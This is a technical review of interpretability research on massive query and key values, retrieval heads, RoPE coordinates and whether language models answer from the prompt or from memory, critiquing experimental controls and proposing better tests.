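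The passkey task is an awkward example of contextual understanding. Jin and colleagues describe it as a good test of retrieval because it does not require the model to understand the text. The collapse in passkey performance is therefore evidence about the model's ability to locate and copy a string, and evidence about understanding has to come from the other tasks.

### Which entries the intervention overwrites

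The intervention's formula selects the largest entry in each head, separately for each token, without applying the threshold that defines a massive value. According to the accompanying text, the intervention replaces values at the massive indices, but the formula selects an entry even in a head that has no massive values.

The difference matters because massive coordinates are unevenly distributed. Llama-2-7B averages about 1.4 per head in its queries, so some heads are likely to have none and others several. The intervention overwrites the largest ordinary entry in a head with none, and leaves two massive entries in place in a head with three. The largest entry may also be at different coordinates for different tokens, in which case overwriting it creates differences between keys that had been alike. The experiment measures the effect of overwriting the largest entry everywhere, which is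 a broader treatment than removing the massive values.

The formula also has no absolute-value sign, so, read literally, it selects the largest positive entry even when a negative entry has a larger magnitude. In the eight-coordinate head used earlier to explain the threshold, token A has a massive entry of −20, and its largest positive entry is 2. The literal formula overwrites the 2 and leaves the −20 unchanged, while the control, which uses $\arg\min$, overwrites the −20.

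The results make this literal reading unlikely, at least for the control. Under RoPE, reversing the signs of a query pair and the matching key pair leaves the attention score unchanged, so about half of the massive values should be negative. Overwriting the most negative entries would therefore remove many massive values. In an extended control on Qwen2.5-7B, Jin and colleagues overwrote up to 20 of the smallest entries in each head. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 85% on GSM8K, between 51% and 57% on AQUA, and above 90% on IMDB. This stability makes sense if "smallest" means closest to zero.

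### The replacement and the control

Jin and colleagues compared several replacement constants to check that their result does not depend on the choice. These are the scores for Llama3-8B after they overwrote the largest entries:

| Replacement | GSM8K | AQUA | IMDB | Passkey, 6 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the tensor | 4.0% | 9.7% | 11.0% | 9% |
| Zero | 1.6% | 8.1% | 13.4% | 8% |
| Minimum | 2.7% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 9% |

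The mean over all tokens, heads and coordinates is probably close to zero, because it combines positive and negative numbers. Replacing the large entries with the mean is then almost the same as replacing them with zero, so the agreement between the two results is not very informative. The same applies to the minimum if it means the smallest absolute value.

None of these constants preserves the typical size of the entry it replaces. In LLaMA2's residual stream, setting the massive activations to zero destroyed the model's performance, but replacing them with their own means did no harm. Without an equivalent test on queries, the collapse on GSM8K and passkey retrieval could have come from losing information in the large entries or from losing a constant that the heads need to work.

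The Gemma 7B head with the apostrophe pattern shows how much a head can depend on such a constant. Its large slow pair alone gives the start marker about 1,000 times as much attention as an ordinary token. Suppose the pair's larger coordinates in the ordinary query (11.3) and the ordinary key (11.2) are the largest entries of their vectors, and the marker's largest entry is in another pair. Replacing those two entries with zero makes the pair's dot product with the ordinary query zero for an ordinary key and about 10 for the marker's key. After division by $\sqrt{256}$, the marker receives only about twice as much attention as an ordinary token.

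The head would thus lose most of its attention sink and spread its attention over tokens it normally ignores. Retrieval could fail for this reason even if the large entries had contained no information about the prompt. Replacing each large query entry with its own mean, before rotation, would help separate the two explanations.

For Gemma2-9B, Jin and colleagues also tried replacing entries with the maximum. GSM8K accuracy fell to 14.7% when they overwrote the largest entries but stayed at 81.4% when they overwrote the smallest. Given the second result, the constant they used was probably much smaller than the largest number in the whole tensor. Suppose it was that largest number, say 20, and that a head has 256 coordinates. Overwriting the smallest entry would then put a 20 in every query and key. In roughly one key out of 256, the 20 would be in the same coordinate as in the query and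 add $20 \times 20/\sqrt{256} = 25$ to the score, enough to attract almost all the attention. A model could hardly solve 81% of the problems under such conditions. The result for the largest entries is difficult to interpret without knowing the constant.

A more basic weakness of the control is that it replaces numbers close to zero with another number close to zero. If a head's vector has 127 entries drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, plus one entry of 10, setting the large entry to zero removes 44% of the vector's squared length. Doing the same to the 20 entries closest to zero removes about 0.1%.

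Such a small change unsurprisingly leaves every task intact. The control rules out that the software itself damages the model, or that changing any entry would be harmful. It cannot show that the large entries have a special connection with context, because it causes no damage to compare across tasks. To test this, an experimenter could add random noise to the ordinary query and key entries until accuracy on Cities fell to the same 88%. If the noise also reduced accuracy on the six-digit passkey to 9%, the contrast between tasks would be a general effect of damaged attention. If passkey accuracy stayed high, the case for a special role of the large entries would be much stronger.

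### Two models without RoPE

Jin and colleagues applied the same intervention to OPT-2.7B and Jamba-1.5-mini, neither of which uses RoPE.

| Model | GSM8K | Cities | Chance-corrected loss, GSM8K | Chance-corrected loss, Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 5.0 → 2.0 | 76.0 → 60.1 | 60% | 61% |
| Jamba-1.5-mini | 72.8 → 50.2 | 96.5 → 75.2 | 31% | 46% |

They interpret the damage to both tasks as a sign that large entries in models without RoPE mix positional and semantic information, whereas RoPE lets a model separate the two. The chance-corrected losses support part of this comparison. OPT loses about the same share of its ability on both tasks, and Jamba loses more on Cities than on GSM8K, while the three models with RoPE lose more on GSM8K.

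Overwriting the large entries harms factual recall no more in Jamba, which does not use RoPE, than in Gemma2-9B, which does. Jamba's accuracy on Cities falls by 21.3 points and Gemma2-9B's by 23.3, though Jin and colleagues call the first result a substantial impact and the second relatively strong performance. After correction for guessing, the losses are 46% and 47%. Jamba therefore differs from the RoPE models in mathematics, where it keeps more than two thirds of its accuracy.

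Jamba's architecture offers another explanation for that. The intervention doesn't change its many Mamba layers, which can carry the quantities in a math problem forward even when attention fails. OPT has attention in every layer, but it solved only 5% of the GSM8K problems before the intervention, so its fall to 2% is weak evidence of how a capable model would respond.

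## Interventions on the heads that read from the prompt

Jin and colleagues overwrote large query and key entries in every attention head at once, so a resulting failure can start in any of the model's hundreds of heads, including heads that have little to do with finding text in the prompt. Other researchers first identify the heads that read the relevant passage, then remove them, zero some of their coordinates, or adjust their queries and keys so that the heads attend to the passage more.

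### Retrieval heads and the copying score

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified such heads in three steps. (This work is separate from the 2026 paper on RoPE Profiler by Wu, Du and Peng.)

1. They insert a sentence, the needle, into a long text about other things and ask a question that only the needle answers.
2. At each token of the answer, they look at where each head puts its largest attention weight. If that weight falls on a needle token, and the model generates the same token, the head has copied it.
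3. The head's score is the number of needle tokens it copied divided by the length of the needle. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

They averaged the score over about 600 tests, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. They classified 3–6% of heads as retrieval heads, and 45–73% of heads never copied anything. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, 12 heads copied at least one token in every text, while weaker heads did so only in some texts.

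The score does not depend on the size of any query or key entry, so it selects heads without assuming anything about massive values. Other methods select different heads, however. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues) adds up each head's attention from the question to the text, and reports that the heads selected this way retrieve better.

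### Removing retrieval heads

When Wu and colleagues masked the 20 strongest retrieval heads of the long-context Llama-2-7B, its needle score was 63.6. With 20 random heads masked, it was 94.7. They then tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which has 1,024 heads, on other tasks:

| Task | Nothing masked | 50 retrieval heads | 100 retrieval heads | 50 random heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
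| Questions about recent news articles | 55.7 | 47.5 | 32.3 | 56.7 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K, with written reasoning | 45.1 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| MMLU, with written reasoning | 43.6 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 29.3 |
| MMLU, direct answer | 57.0 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 54.2 |

(The news scores measure word overlap with the correct answer. The others are accuracies in percent.)

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, with four options per question. When the model answers directly, masking 100 retrieval heads removes only 9% of its above-chance accuracy. The median loss on factual questions in Jin and colleagues' experiment was 47%. The models and questions differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the damage to recall in that experiment came from heads other than retrieval heads. The news questions also need only short answers, but the same masking removes about 40%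 of the score. The contrast between MMLU and the news questions is better evidence for a division between reading and recall than the contrast between passkeys and yes/no questions, because masking random heads hardly affects MMLU or the news questions.

The two MMLU rows use the same questions and draw on the same stored knowledge, but masking retrieval heads reduces the model to chance only when it reasons in writing. A model that reasons in writing must keep referring to the question and its own earlier steps, so retrieval heads matter even when the facts come from training. GSM8K is a poor test of their contribution because masking 100 random heads already halves the score.

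Wu and colleagues also found that masking retrieval heads in Jamba lowered its needle score more than masking random heads did. A model can therefore develop retrieval heads without RoPE and without the aligned pattern of large entries.

Masking a head removes its whole contribution, so it can show which heads read from the prompt but not whether a failure comes from their queries, keys or value vectors. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) provides some evidence on this from 0.6-billion-parameter models trained from scratch. The baseline had 128 coordinates in each query, key and value vector and scored 31.3 on a set of long-context tasks. Widening only the queries and keys to 512 coordinates, with half as many heads, raised the score to 37.8, while widening only the value vectors left it at 31.3. These results suggest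 that choosing where to read limits retrieval more than passing on what was read, but the evidence is weak because each design had only three training runs and scores varied by several points between runs.

### Slow and fast coordinates in retrieval heads

Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, expected heads that read over long distances to make little use of fast-rotating coordinates, whose contribution to the score changes with distance. They first tested this by training a single attention layer to look up items, with and without RoPE. The fast coordinates of the queries and keys became smaller than the slow ones only when the layer used RoPE. This is the kind of controlled comparison that was missing for full-sized models, but it shows a general trend across coordinates rather than a few massive values.

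In three full-sized models, they then zeroed coordinates in the heads that pay the most attention to the prompt's documents. Each prompt contained 20 documents, one of which held the answer. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Coordinates zeroed, of 128 | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| 32 fast | 53.4 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| 16 slow | 27.7 | 46.2 | 19.9 |
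| 32 slow | 15.2 | 36.6 | 0.6 |

In Llama, the damage depends on how far the answer is from the question. Zeroing 16 slow coordinates cuts accuracy from 60.5% to 13.8% when the answer is in the first document, but does not lower it when the answer is in the last one, right before the question. OLMo shows the same difference, whereas Qwen fails at every position. Jin and colleagues' intervention destroyed passkey retrieval in Llama3-8B even in prompts of fewer than 128 tokens, so it seems to do more than prevent reading over long distances.

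Cengizhan Bayram extended these experiments in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, a June 2026 study with two hypotheses. The prevention hypothesis is that a larger RoPE base, which slows the rotation, leads to fewer retrieval heads. The degradation hypothesis is that a coordinate's "utility" shows whether retrieval depends on it, so zeroing coordinates should harm retrieval only if their utility is high.

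The utility of coordinate $d$ is the sum of the absolute weights in its row of the query matrix:

$$u_d = \sum_r |W_Q[d,r]|.$$

Chiang and Yogatama had used this sum for a quick inspection. They warned that it might not reflect a coordinate's importance, and instead trained a mask to find the coordinates that a head could lose without changing its output. Bayram's test applies only to the sum.

| Model | RoPE base | Retrieval heads | Utility in retrieval heads compared with other heads |
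|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 42 (4.1%) | no significant difference |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 47 (4.6%) | no significant difference |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87 (8.5%) | higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59 (7.5%) | lower |

The number of retrieval heads does not fall as the base grows, which goes against the prevention hypothesis. But the four models also differ in training data, tokenizer and architecture, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the base. Utility does not consistently identify retrieval heads either, since it is higher in one model and lower in another.

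Bayram then tested whether recalling the needle, a passphrase of five random characters, depends on these heads. Removing OLMo-2's 87 retrieval heads reduced its recall from 100% to 0%, while removing 87 other heads had no effect. Removing 58 retrieval heads from Qwen2.5-7B reduced its recall to 58%.

To test the degradation hypothesis, Bayram zeroed 16 of the 128 coordinates in each of OLMo-2's 30 strongest retrieval heads. Each condition used the same 200 prompts of 4,096 tokens.

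| Coordinates zeroed | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 16 with the highest utility | 100% |
| 16 with the lowest utility | 98.5% |
| 16 at random | 100% |
| 16 fastest | 100% |
| 16 slowest | 88.5% |
| 16 slowest, in other heads of the same layers | 100% |

The high-utility coordinates were dispensable, and zeroing the low-utility ones lost only three answers out of 200. A coordinate's speed of rotation mattered far more than its utility. Zeroing the 32 slowest coordinates reduced recall to 17.5%, while zeroing 32 random ones left it at 98%.

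The perfect score after zeroing high-utility coordinates could partly reflect a weak intervention, because the 30 heads are only about a third of OLMo-2's retrieval heads. In Qwen2.5-14B, zeroing slow coordinates in 30% of the retrieval heads lowered recall by 4.5 points, but zeroing them in all the retrieval heads lowered it by 97.5 points. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing. The 30 heads are about half of its retrieval heads, and zeroing their 16 slowest coordinates reduced recall to 31%, while zeroing the 16 with the highest utility left it near 100%.

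Bayram found that slow coordinates also matter in Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and used the two Llama models only in the search for heads. The Mistral result depends on how the heads are selected. With the quick method, which checks attention only at the start of the answer, zeroing slow coordinates did more harm in the supposed non-retrieval heads than in the retrieval heads. With a score closer to that of Wu and colleagues, zeroing them in the retrieval heads reduced recall to zero, while zeroing them in the other heads left it at 100%.

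### Do high-utility coordinates coincide with massive values?

Bayram did not measure massive values, so the overlap is unknown. There are several reasons to expect it to be partial.

A query entry is the product of a row of $W_Q$ and the incoming vector, so it depends on how well the two match as well as on the size of the row. If the incoming vector is (3, −3, 3, −3), the row (2, 2, 2, 2) has a utility of 8 but produces an entry of 0, because the products cancel. The row (1, −1, 1, −1) has a utility of only 4 but produces an entry of 12. Utility also leaves out later steps that can enlarge an entry, such as the bias terms in Qwen2.5 and the gains of QK normalisation in OLMo-2. Because utility is a property of the query matrix, it cannot identify a coordinate that is massive only in the keys.

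Bayram's high-utility group is also larger than the set of massive query coordinates, with 16 coordinates per head compared with an average of about one and a half in Llama-2-7B. Jin and colleagues claim that the model needs the massive coordinates to read its prompt. Removing Bayram's group did no harm, but this is evidence against their claim only if the group contained the massive coordinates.

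Massive values lie mostly in slow pairs, so zeroing slow coordinates is more likely to remove them. The 16 slowest coordinates are the last 8 of a head's 64 pairs, and the 32 slowest are the last 16. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the large pair described earlier is about four fifths of the way along. At the same relative position in a 64-pair head, it would be among the last 16 pairs but not the last 8. If OLMo-2's large entries are in a similar place, zeroing 32 coordinates would remove them and zeroing 16 would not, which would fit the steep fall in recall between zeroing 16 and zeroing 32. A direct test would zero only the massive coordinates in the retrieval heads, and then zero the remaining slow ones.

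Bayram compared equal numbers of coordinates within the same heads, so the number of coordinates cannot explain the difference, as it could in Jin and colleagues' design. But because Bayram set the coordinates to zero, the results still do not show whether the heads lost information about the text or only a fixed offset.

Bayram measures only needle recall and perplexity on ordinary text, and does not include any task that relies on stored knowledge. Zeroing the 16 slowest coordinates raised perplexity by 0.9% in OLMo-2 and by about 10% in Qwen2.5-7B, but a small rise in perplexity does not show that factual recall is intact.

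### Strengthening attention to the relevant passage

Disrupting part of a model can lower accuracy for many reasons. In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) instead strengthened a direction in the queries and keys and looked for an improvement, which general damage to the model is unlikely to produce.

They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, followed by a question. For each head, they added up the attention from each answer token to the relevant document and averaged this sum over all answer tokens and questions. They call the heads with the highest scores contextual heads. Of the model's 672 heads, 37 scored above 0.1. Only 5 of the top 20 are also among the top 20 retrieval heads, perhaps because this score counts attention to the whole document rather than only to the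 token that the model copies.

To check that these heads influence the answer, Zhu and colleagues first changed the attention weights directly. Raising the relevant document's share of attention in the top 20 heads increased accuracy from 59% to as much as 91.6%. Suppressing that share reduced accuracy to 32.0%, close to the model's 27.6% without the document. This method requires someone to mark the relevant document in advance.

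Once trained, focus directions do not need that label. For each head, Zhu and colleagues trained one vector $d_Q$ for the queries and another, $d_K$, for the keys, keeping the model's weights fixed. They trained the vectors to maximise attention to the relevant document, using prompts that contained no other documents. On new prompts with all 20 documents, they added $\alpha d_Q$ to every query and $\alpha d_K$ to every key. The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses the direction.

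The table shows what happened when they did this in the top five heads. The attention figures are averages over those heads.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Relevant document | 19 other documents | Attention sink | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 9% | 37% | 37% | 54.8% |
| 0 | 20% | 45% | 20% | 59.4% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 47% | 8% | 63.7% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 47% | 1% | 66.7% |

The additional attention to the relevant document comes mostly from the sink. The arithmetic of the intervention helps to explain why. After the shift, the dot product with key $k_j$ is

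$$q \cdot k_j + \alpha\, d_Q \cdot k_j + \alpha\, q \cdot d_K + \alpha^2\, d_Q \cdot d_K.$$

The last two terms are the same for every key, so they do not affect the weights. (This assumes that the vectors are added after RoPE, as the paper's formula implies. If they were added before RoPE, they would also favour certain distances.) The only remaining change to the scores is $\alpha\, d_Q \cdot k_j$, a fixed bias towards certain kinds of key. The question comes after the documents, so the documents' keys cannot depend on it, and this bias cannot identify the relevant document on its own. It can shift attention from the sink to certain kinds of text, but the original query still has to match the document to the question.

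Adding a constant to the queries can thus change how much a model reads from its prompt, even though the constant contains no information about the prompt. A massive query entry that is the same across prompts could work the same way.

In these five heads, the attention sink almost disappears and accuracy rises. Losing the sink is therefore not harmful in itself in heads that read the relevant passage, although it may be in others. This bears on one possible explanation for the collapse in Jin and colleagues' experiment, which is that heads fail to retrieve because they lose their sink. When Zhu and colleagues applied the directions to 100 heads with $\alpha = 1$, accuracy fell to 3.1%.

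The best accuracy was 67.1%, with 20 heads and $\alpha = 0.3$. With the same 20 heads and $\alpha = 1$, accuracy fell to 45.8%. At that setting, the most distracting irrelevant document received about as much attention in the top five heads as the relevant one. The same method raised accuracy from 66.6% to 73.8% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 65.2% to 73.5% in Ministral-8B-Instruct.

Results were mixed on a broader long-context benchmark. With prompts of 64,000 tokens, the best positive setting raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 41.5 to 42.2 but lowered that of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 48.8 to 47.9. Zhu and colleagues emphasise that a positive or negative direction improved 34 of 48 task categories, but they tried four settings in each. If each setting had an independent 50% chance of beating the original score, at least one would do so in 94% of categories.

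They did not report whether the focus directions lie along massive coordinates. They measured attention separately for correct and wrong answers, using only questions that the model could answer when it saw the relevant document alone. Without intervention, the top five heads gave the relevant document 28% of their attention when the answer was correct and 10% when it was wrong. Attention to a known passage may therefore be a better basis for detecting context use than the size of query and key entries. But these are averages over many questions, and some of the correct answers may have come from the model's memory.

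## Giving the model a context that contradicts its memory

When the prompt and the model's memory agree, the answer doesn't show which one the model used. An experimenter can tell them apart by writing "The capital of Poland is London" in the prompt and then asking for the capital. The model used the prompt if it answers "London" and its memory if it answers "Warsaw". This tests context use more directly than comparing passkeys with questions about cities, because the question and the length of the answer are the same for both sources. The experimenter also knows the source of each answer, which an indicator for single answers requires.

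Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran this test on 31 models. They paired 218 countries with the capitals of other countries to make 47,299 prompts, and recorded whether a model answered with the true capital or the false one. They also measured how well each model recalls facts without a false statement, because a model cannot answer from memory if it never stored the fact. For example, when the prompt named the wrong author for a book, small models hardly ever gave the true one, but GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author without the false statement either, so their answers are not evidence of strong reliance on the prompt.

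### The New York test

Jin and colleagues added false statements to their Cities questions. In their example, they tell the model that geographical knowledge has changed and that New York now belongs to the United Kingdom, then ask whether it is still a city in the United States. They treat the real-world answer, yes, as correct. The intact Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50%, compared with 99.4% and 97.7% without the false statements. After Jin and colleagues disrupted the massive values, the models scored significantly above chance.

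This improvement is more informative than another fall in accuracy would be. Many kinds of damage could make a model fail at passkeys or arithmetic, but a model that had merely become worse at answering should not do better here. The interpretation depends on why the starting point was 50%, which has several possible explanations.

Cities contains both true and false statements. One false statement puts the Polish city of Lodz in the Dominican Republic. Jin and colleagues show how they altered a true statement but not how they altered a false one. They may have used only true statements. If they used false ones too, they may have moved Lodz to a third country, such as Brazil, and asked whether it was in the Dominican Republic. The answer would then be no according to both the model's memory and the prompt. Or they may have moved Lodz to the Dominican Republic, so that the answer would be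 no according to memory but yes according to the prompt.

The table gives the score for each design, assuming that the model knows every fact and that half of the statements in the mixed designs are false.

| What the model does | True statements only | Half false, city moved to a third country | Half false, city moved to the country in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers from memory | 100% | 100% | 100% |
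| Always answers from the prompt | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Uses each source half the time | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always says "no" | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Always says "yes" | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Jin and colleagues say the false context misleads the models into guessing randomly. But if they moved the cities in false statements to a third country, a model that always followed the prompt would also score 50%, because the prompt would contradict memory on only half of the questions. In the other two designs, always following the prompt would give 0%, and a score of 50% would mean that the models guessed or followed the prompt about half the time.

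Separate scores for true and false statements would remove much of this uncertainty. In the third-country design, a model that follows the prompt gets every true statement wrong and every false one right, while a model that guesses gets about half of each right. However, a model that always says "no" would get the same scores as one that follows the prompt. Asking which country the city is in avoids that problem, because the answer from the prompt differs from the answer in the model's memory.

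The score after disruption is ambiguous too. If all the statements were true, a disrupted model could beat chance by saying "yes" more often. In the mixed designs, it would have to tell true statements from false ones to beat chance, but the false context could still influence many of its answers. The disrupted Llama3-8B judged 88% of the Cities statements correctly without that context. If it followed the false context half the time in the third-country design, it would still score about 69%.

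### Answering from memory or missing the false statement

Jin and colleagues conclude that a disrupted model can no longer process the misleading context and defaults to its parametric knowledge. The scores would be the same if the problem were narrower and the model understood each sentence but failed to connect the statement about New York with the question about New York. It would then treat the question as an ordinary Cities question, which it can usually answer. General damage to attention could cause this, because the model needs only a few neighbouring words to understand the question but has to carry information from one sentence to the next to be misled.

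An experimenter could ask the disrupted model for the name of a country in three situations to tell whether it is failing to connect the sentences or favoring its memory.

| Prompt | Model connects the sentences but prefers memory | Model fails to connect the sentences |
|---|---|---|
| States that New York is now in the United Kingdom, then asks where New York is | United States | United States |
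| Makes the same statement, then asks where the statement puts New York | United Kingdom | United States, or no clear answer |
| States that an invented city is in Peru, then asks where that city is | Peru | a guess |

Both explanations predict the same answer to the New York question, the only one of the three that resembles Jin and colleagues' test. The other two questions distinguish between the explanations. Another version could put the false statement inside the question, for example by asking which country the now British city of New York is in. If the disruption mainly cuts connections between sentences, this wording should mislead the model again.

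Even if the connection has failed, the large entries may have no special role in it. If comparable noise in the ordinary query and key entries also removed the false statement's influence, the New York result would be a general effect of weakened attention.

The distance between the statement and the question also matters, because it changes how often intact models answer from the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a text about plant cells between the two. In Pythia-2.8B, 128 tokens raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 29% to 93%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, the text lowered the share, by up to 28 and 39 percentage points respectively. A fall in context use at longer distances would therefore count as an effect of disruption only if the intact model did not show the same fall.

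Wording can have an even larger effect. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that begins "Of course" changed the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points, although the false statement stayed the same. The 50% that Jin and colleagues found may also depend on their wording. "Is New York still a city in the United States?" can be a question about the world or about the story in the prompt, and a "no" may be an answer about the story.

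The false context may also lower accuracy even if the model doesn't rely on the false statement. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites earlier research in which an added passage made models disregard the answer they had learned in training in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. The New York test therefore needs a control prompt that says a different city has changed country. If the intact models also scored 50% with the control prompt, their low score on the original test would not show that they had relied on the statement about New York.

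### Heads that favour memory or context

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) uses path patching to look for the individual attention heads that an answer comes from. The experimenter runs the model on an altered input, records the output of every head, and then inserts one head's recorded output into a run on the original input. If this makes the memorised answer much less likely, that head is important for memory. The same test on the answer given in the prompt identifies context heads.

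To strengthen the model's use of either the prompt or its memory, the second stage of the method removes a chosen percentage of the heads that work against the answer from that source. This is closer to a test of function than the New York experiment because it can shift the model in either direction.

However, memory heads and context heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, according to Fouilhé and colleagues (2025), who introduced the ParaConflict set of conflict questions. An experimenter who labelled heads on one set of prompts could therefore misread their activity on another. The same paper found that the effects of several interventions do not simply add up. Path patching also measures a head's average effect on answers over many prompts, so classifying single answers would require a further step.

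### Attention to the context

A simpler signal is the attention from answer tokens to the prompt, which Zhu and colleagues used to select contextual heads. The sum of this attention over all the supplied documents is called attention mass. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) averaged attention mass over answer tokens and questions, then took the highest-scoring head in each layer. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-1.7B on the same questions, one with eight relevant documents per question and one without documents. The version trained with documents gave significantly more attention to the supplied documents in all four subjects tested, mainly in the middle layers.

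In a related experiment, they fine-tuned models with either relevant or irrelevant documents. The models trained with relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when the documents were misleading or absent. Models trained in different ways thus show a link between higher attention mass and greater reliance on context, but that link may not hold between two answers from the same model.

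Uzunoglu and colleagues also found some causal evidence by fine-tuning only part of the network. Updating only the attention layers improved performance with supporting documents but made the models more vulnerable to conflicting ones, while updating only the feed-forward layers improved accuracy without documents. This is consistent with attention layers reading the context and feed-forward layers recalling stored knowledge. However, the experiment updated attention layers as a whole, so it does not isolate the effect of the queries and keys or of their largest entries.

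In conflict tests, a model may attend to a false statement as much when it rejects the statement as when it accepts it, so attention mass may not show whether an answer came from the context. For example, the reply "New York is still in the United States, despite what the text says" comes from memory, but the model had to read the false statement to reject it. The measure can also include an attention sink if the sink token is part of the documents. In the focus-direction experiments, the relevant document received more attention when the answer was correct than when it was wrong, but a correct answer can come from either the document or memory.

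### Predicting correctness instead of the source

Researchers trying to detect false answers have tested signals on single answers, with a clear measure of success. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) measures how far each head's attention departs from an even spread over all available tokens. It averages this over the answer and trains a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from all heads together whether the answer is correct.

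He reports the AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless probe scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Across three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the scores were 0.89–0.91 on TruthfulQA (a test built around common misconceptions), 0.84–0.85 on trivia questions, and 0.77–0.95 on GSM8K.

The probe works on trivia, where the facts come mostly from training, and on school mathematics, where the prompt supplies the quantities. It therefore responds to something that correct answers of both kinds have in common, and does not show where an answer came from. The signal is also spread across many heads. Without the 50 most influential heads, the AUROC on trivia questions in Llama-3.2-3B was 0.872, slightly higher than the 0.858 with all heads.

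Probes can also read the model's hidden states, the residual-stream vectors between layers. For Llama-3.2-3B, van Dijk quotes AUROC scores of 0.850 on trivia and 0.823 on TruthfulQA for such a probe, compared with 0.835 and 0.906 for his own. He notes that hidden-state probes often learn task-specific patterns and fail on other tasks. These probes also predict correctness, whereas Lookback Lens, an earlier method he describes, is closer to testing where an answer came from, because it compares each head's attention to the supplied context with its attention to the text the model has already generated.

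Fouilhé and colleagues read the hidden states without training a probe. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream after every layer, and compared the probabilities of the true and the false capital. Over 500 prompts per condition, the two probabilities separated clearly only in the second half of the network, in all the model families they tested. This method can track the competition between prompt and memory, but only if they lead to different words. In the last layers it amounts to reading the answer itself, so it could not identify the source when the two agree.

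### Predictors outside the model

Jeripity Venkata examined what can be predicted from the question and the prompt alone. His May 2026 experiment used 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, and paired each with a one-sentence document containing a false answer. In one condition, the model saw only this document and the question. In another, it had already answered the question in an earlier turn. For 100 of the questions, he also told the models to rely on their own knowledge. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

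| Model | Document and question | After its own earlier answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

When models were told to use only the document, nearly all their answers followed it. This instruction changed the result by 29 to 94 percentage points, more than anything else in the experiment. The New York prompt has no such instruction and most resembles the condition with only a document and a question. If Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had behaved like these newer models, they would have followed the false statement nearly every time, which would suggest that the third-country design caused their 50%. That is far from certain, because models differ widely. Jeripity Venkata summarises one older experiment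 in which models kept their trained answer 47% of the time and another in which they followed the text 96% of the time. He attributes the gap to how coherent the false passages were.

When the models had already given their own answer, they were less likely to adopt the false one if the subject's Wikipedia page had more views. Each roughly 2.7-fold increase in page views cut the odds by 31–40%. For Llama, the share of false answers fell from 85% for the least popular third of subjects to 54% for the most popular third. For Gemini, the effect disappears in some versions of the analysis. Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar pattern in 17 of their 31 models, which gave memorised answers more often for countries that appear more often in text, but they found almost no such link in Qwen3-32B.

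An effect of this size is little help in judging whether a model followed the document in a single answer. Llama adopted the false answer more than half the time in all three groups, so the best guess is that it followed the document, whichever group the answer is in. For DeepSeek, knowing the group would raise the share of correct guesses only from 53% to 58%.

In some of the cases that Jeripity Venkata counts as conflicts, the model may not have known the answer. Without a document, the five models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly. In a version of the test that reminded Llama of its earlier answer within a single message, Llama adopted the false answer in 83% of cases where its earlier answer had been wrong and 57% where it had been right. The models may therefore have followed the document in some cases because they had no real knowledge that contradicted it, rather than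 because they trusted it.

### Massive values as a signal for single answers

Jin and colleagues did not compare the size of massive values between answers that followed the false statement and answers that did not. The experiments on attention mass and attention divergence did not test massive values as a signal either. This work therefore provides no AUROC or similar figure for massive values to compare with the 0.77–0.95 for attention divergence, and even that range is for predicting correctness, not use of the context. The New York result does not provide such a figure because it comes from overwriting the entries, not measuring them.

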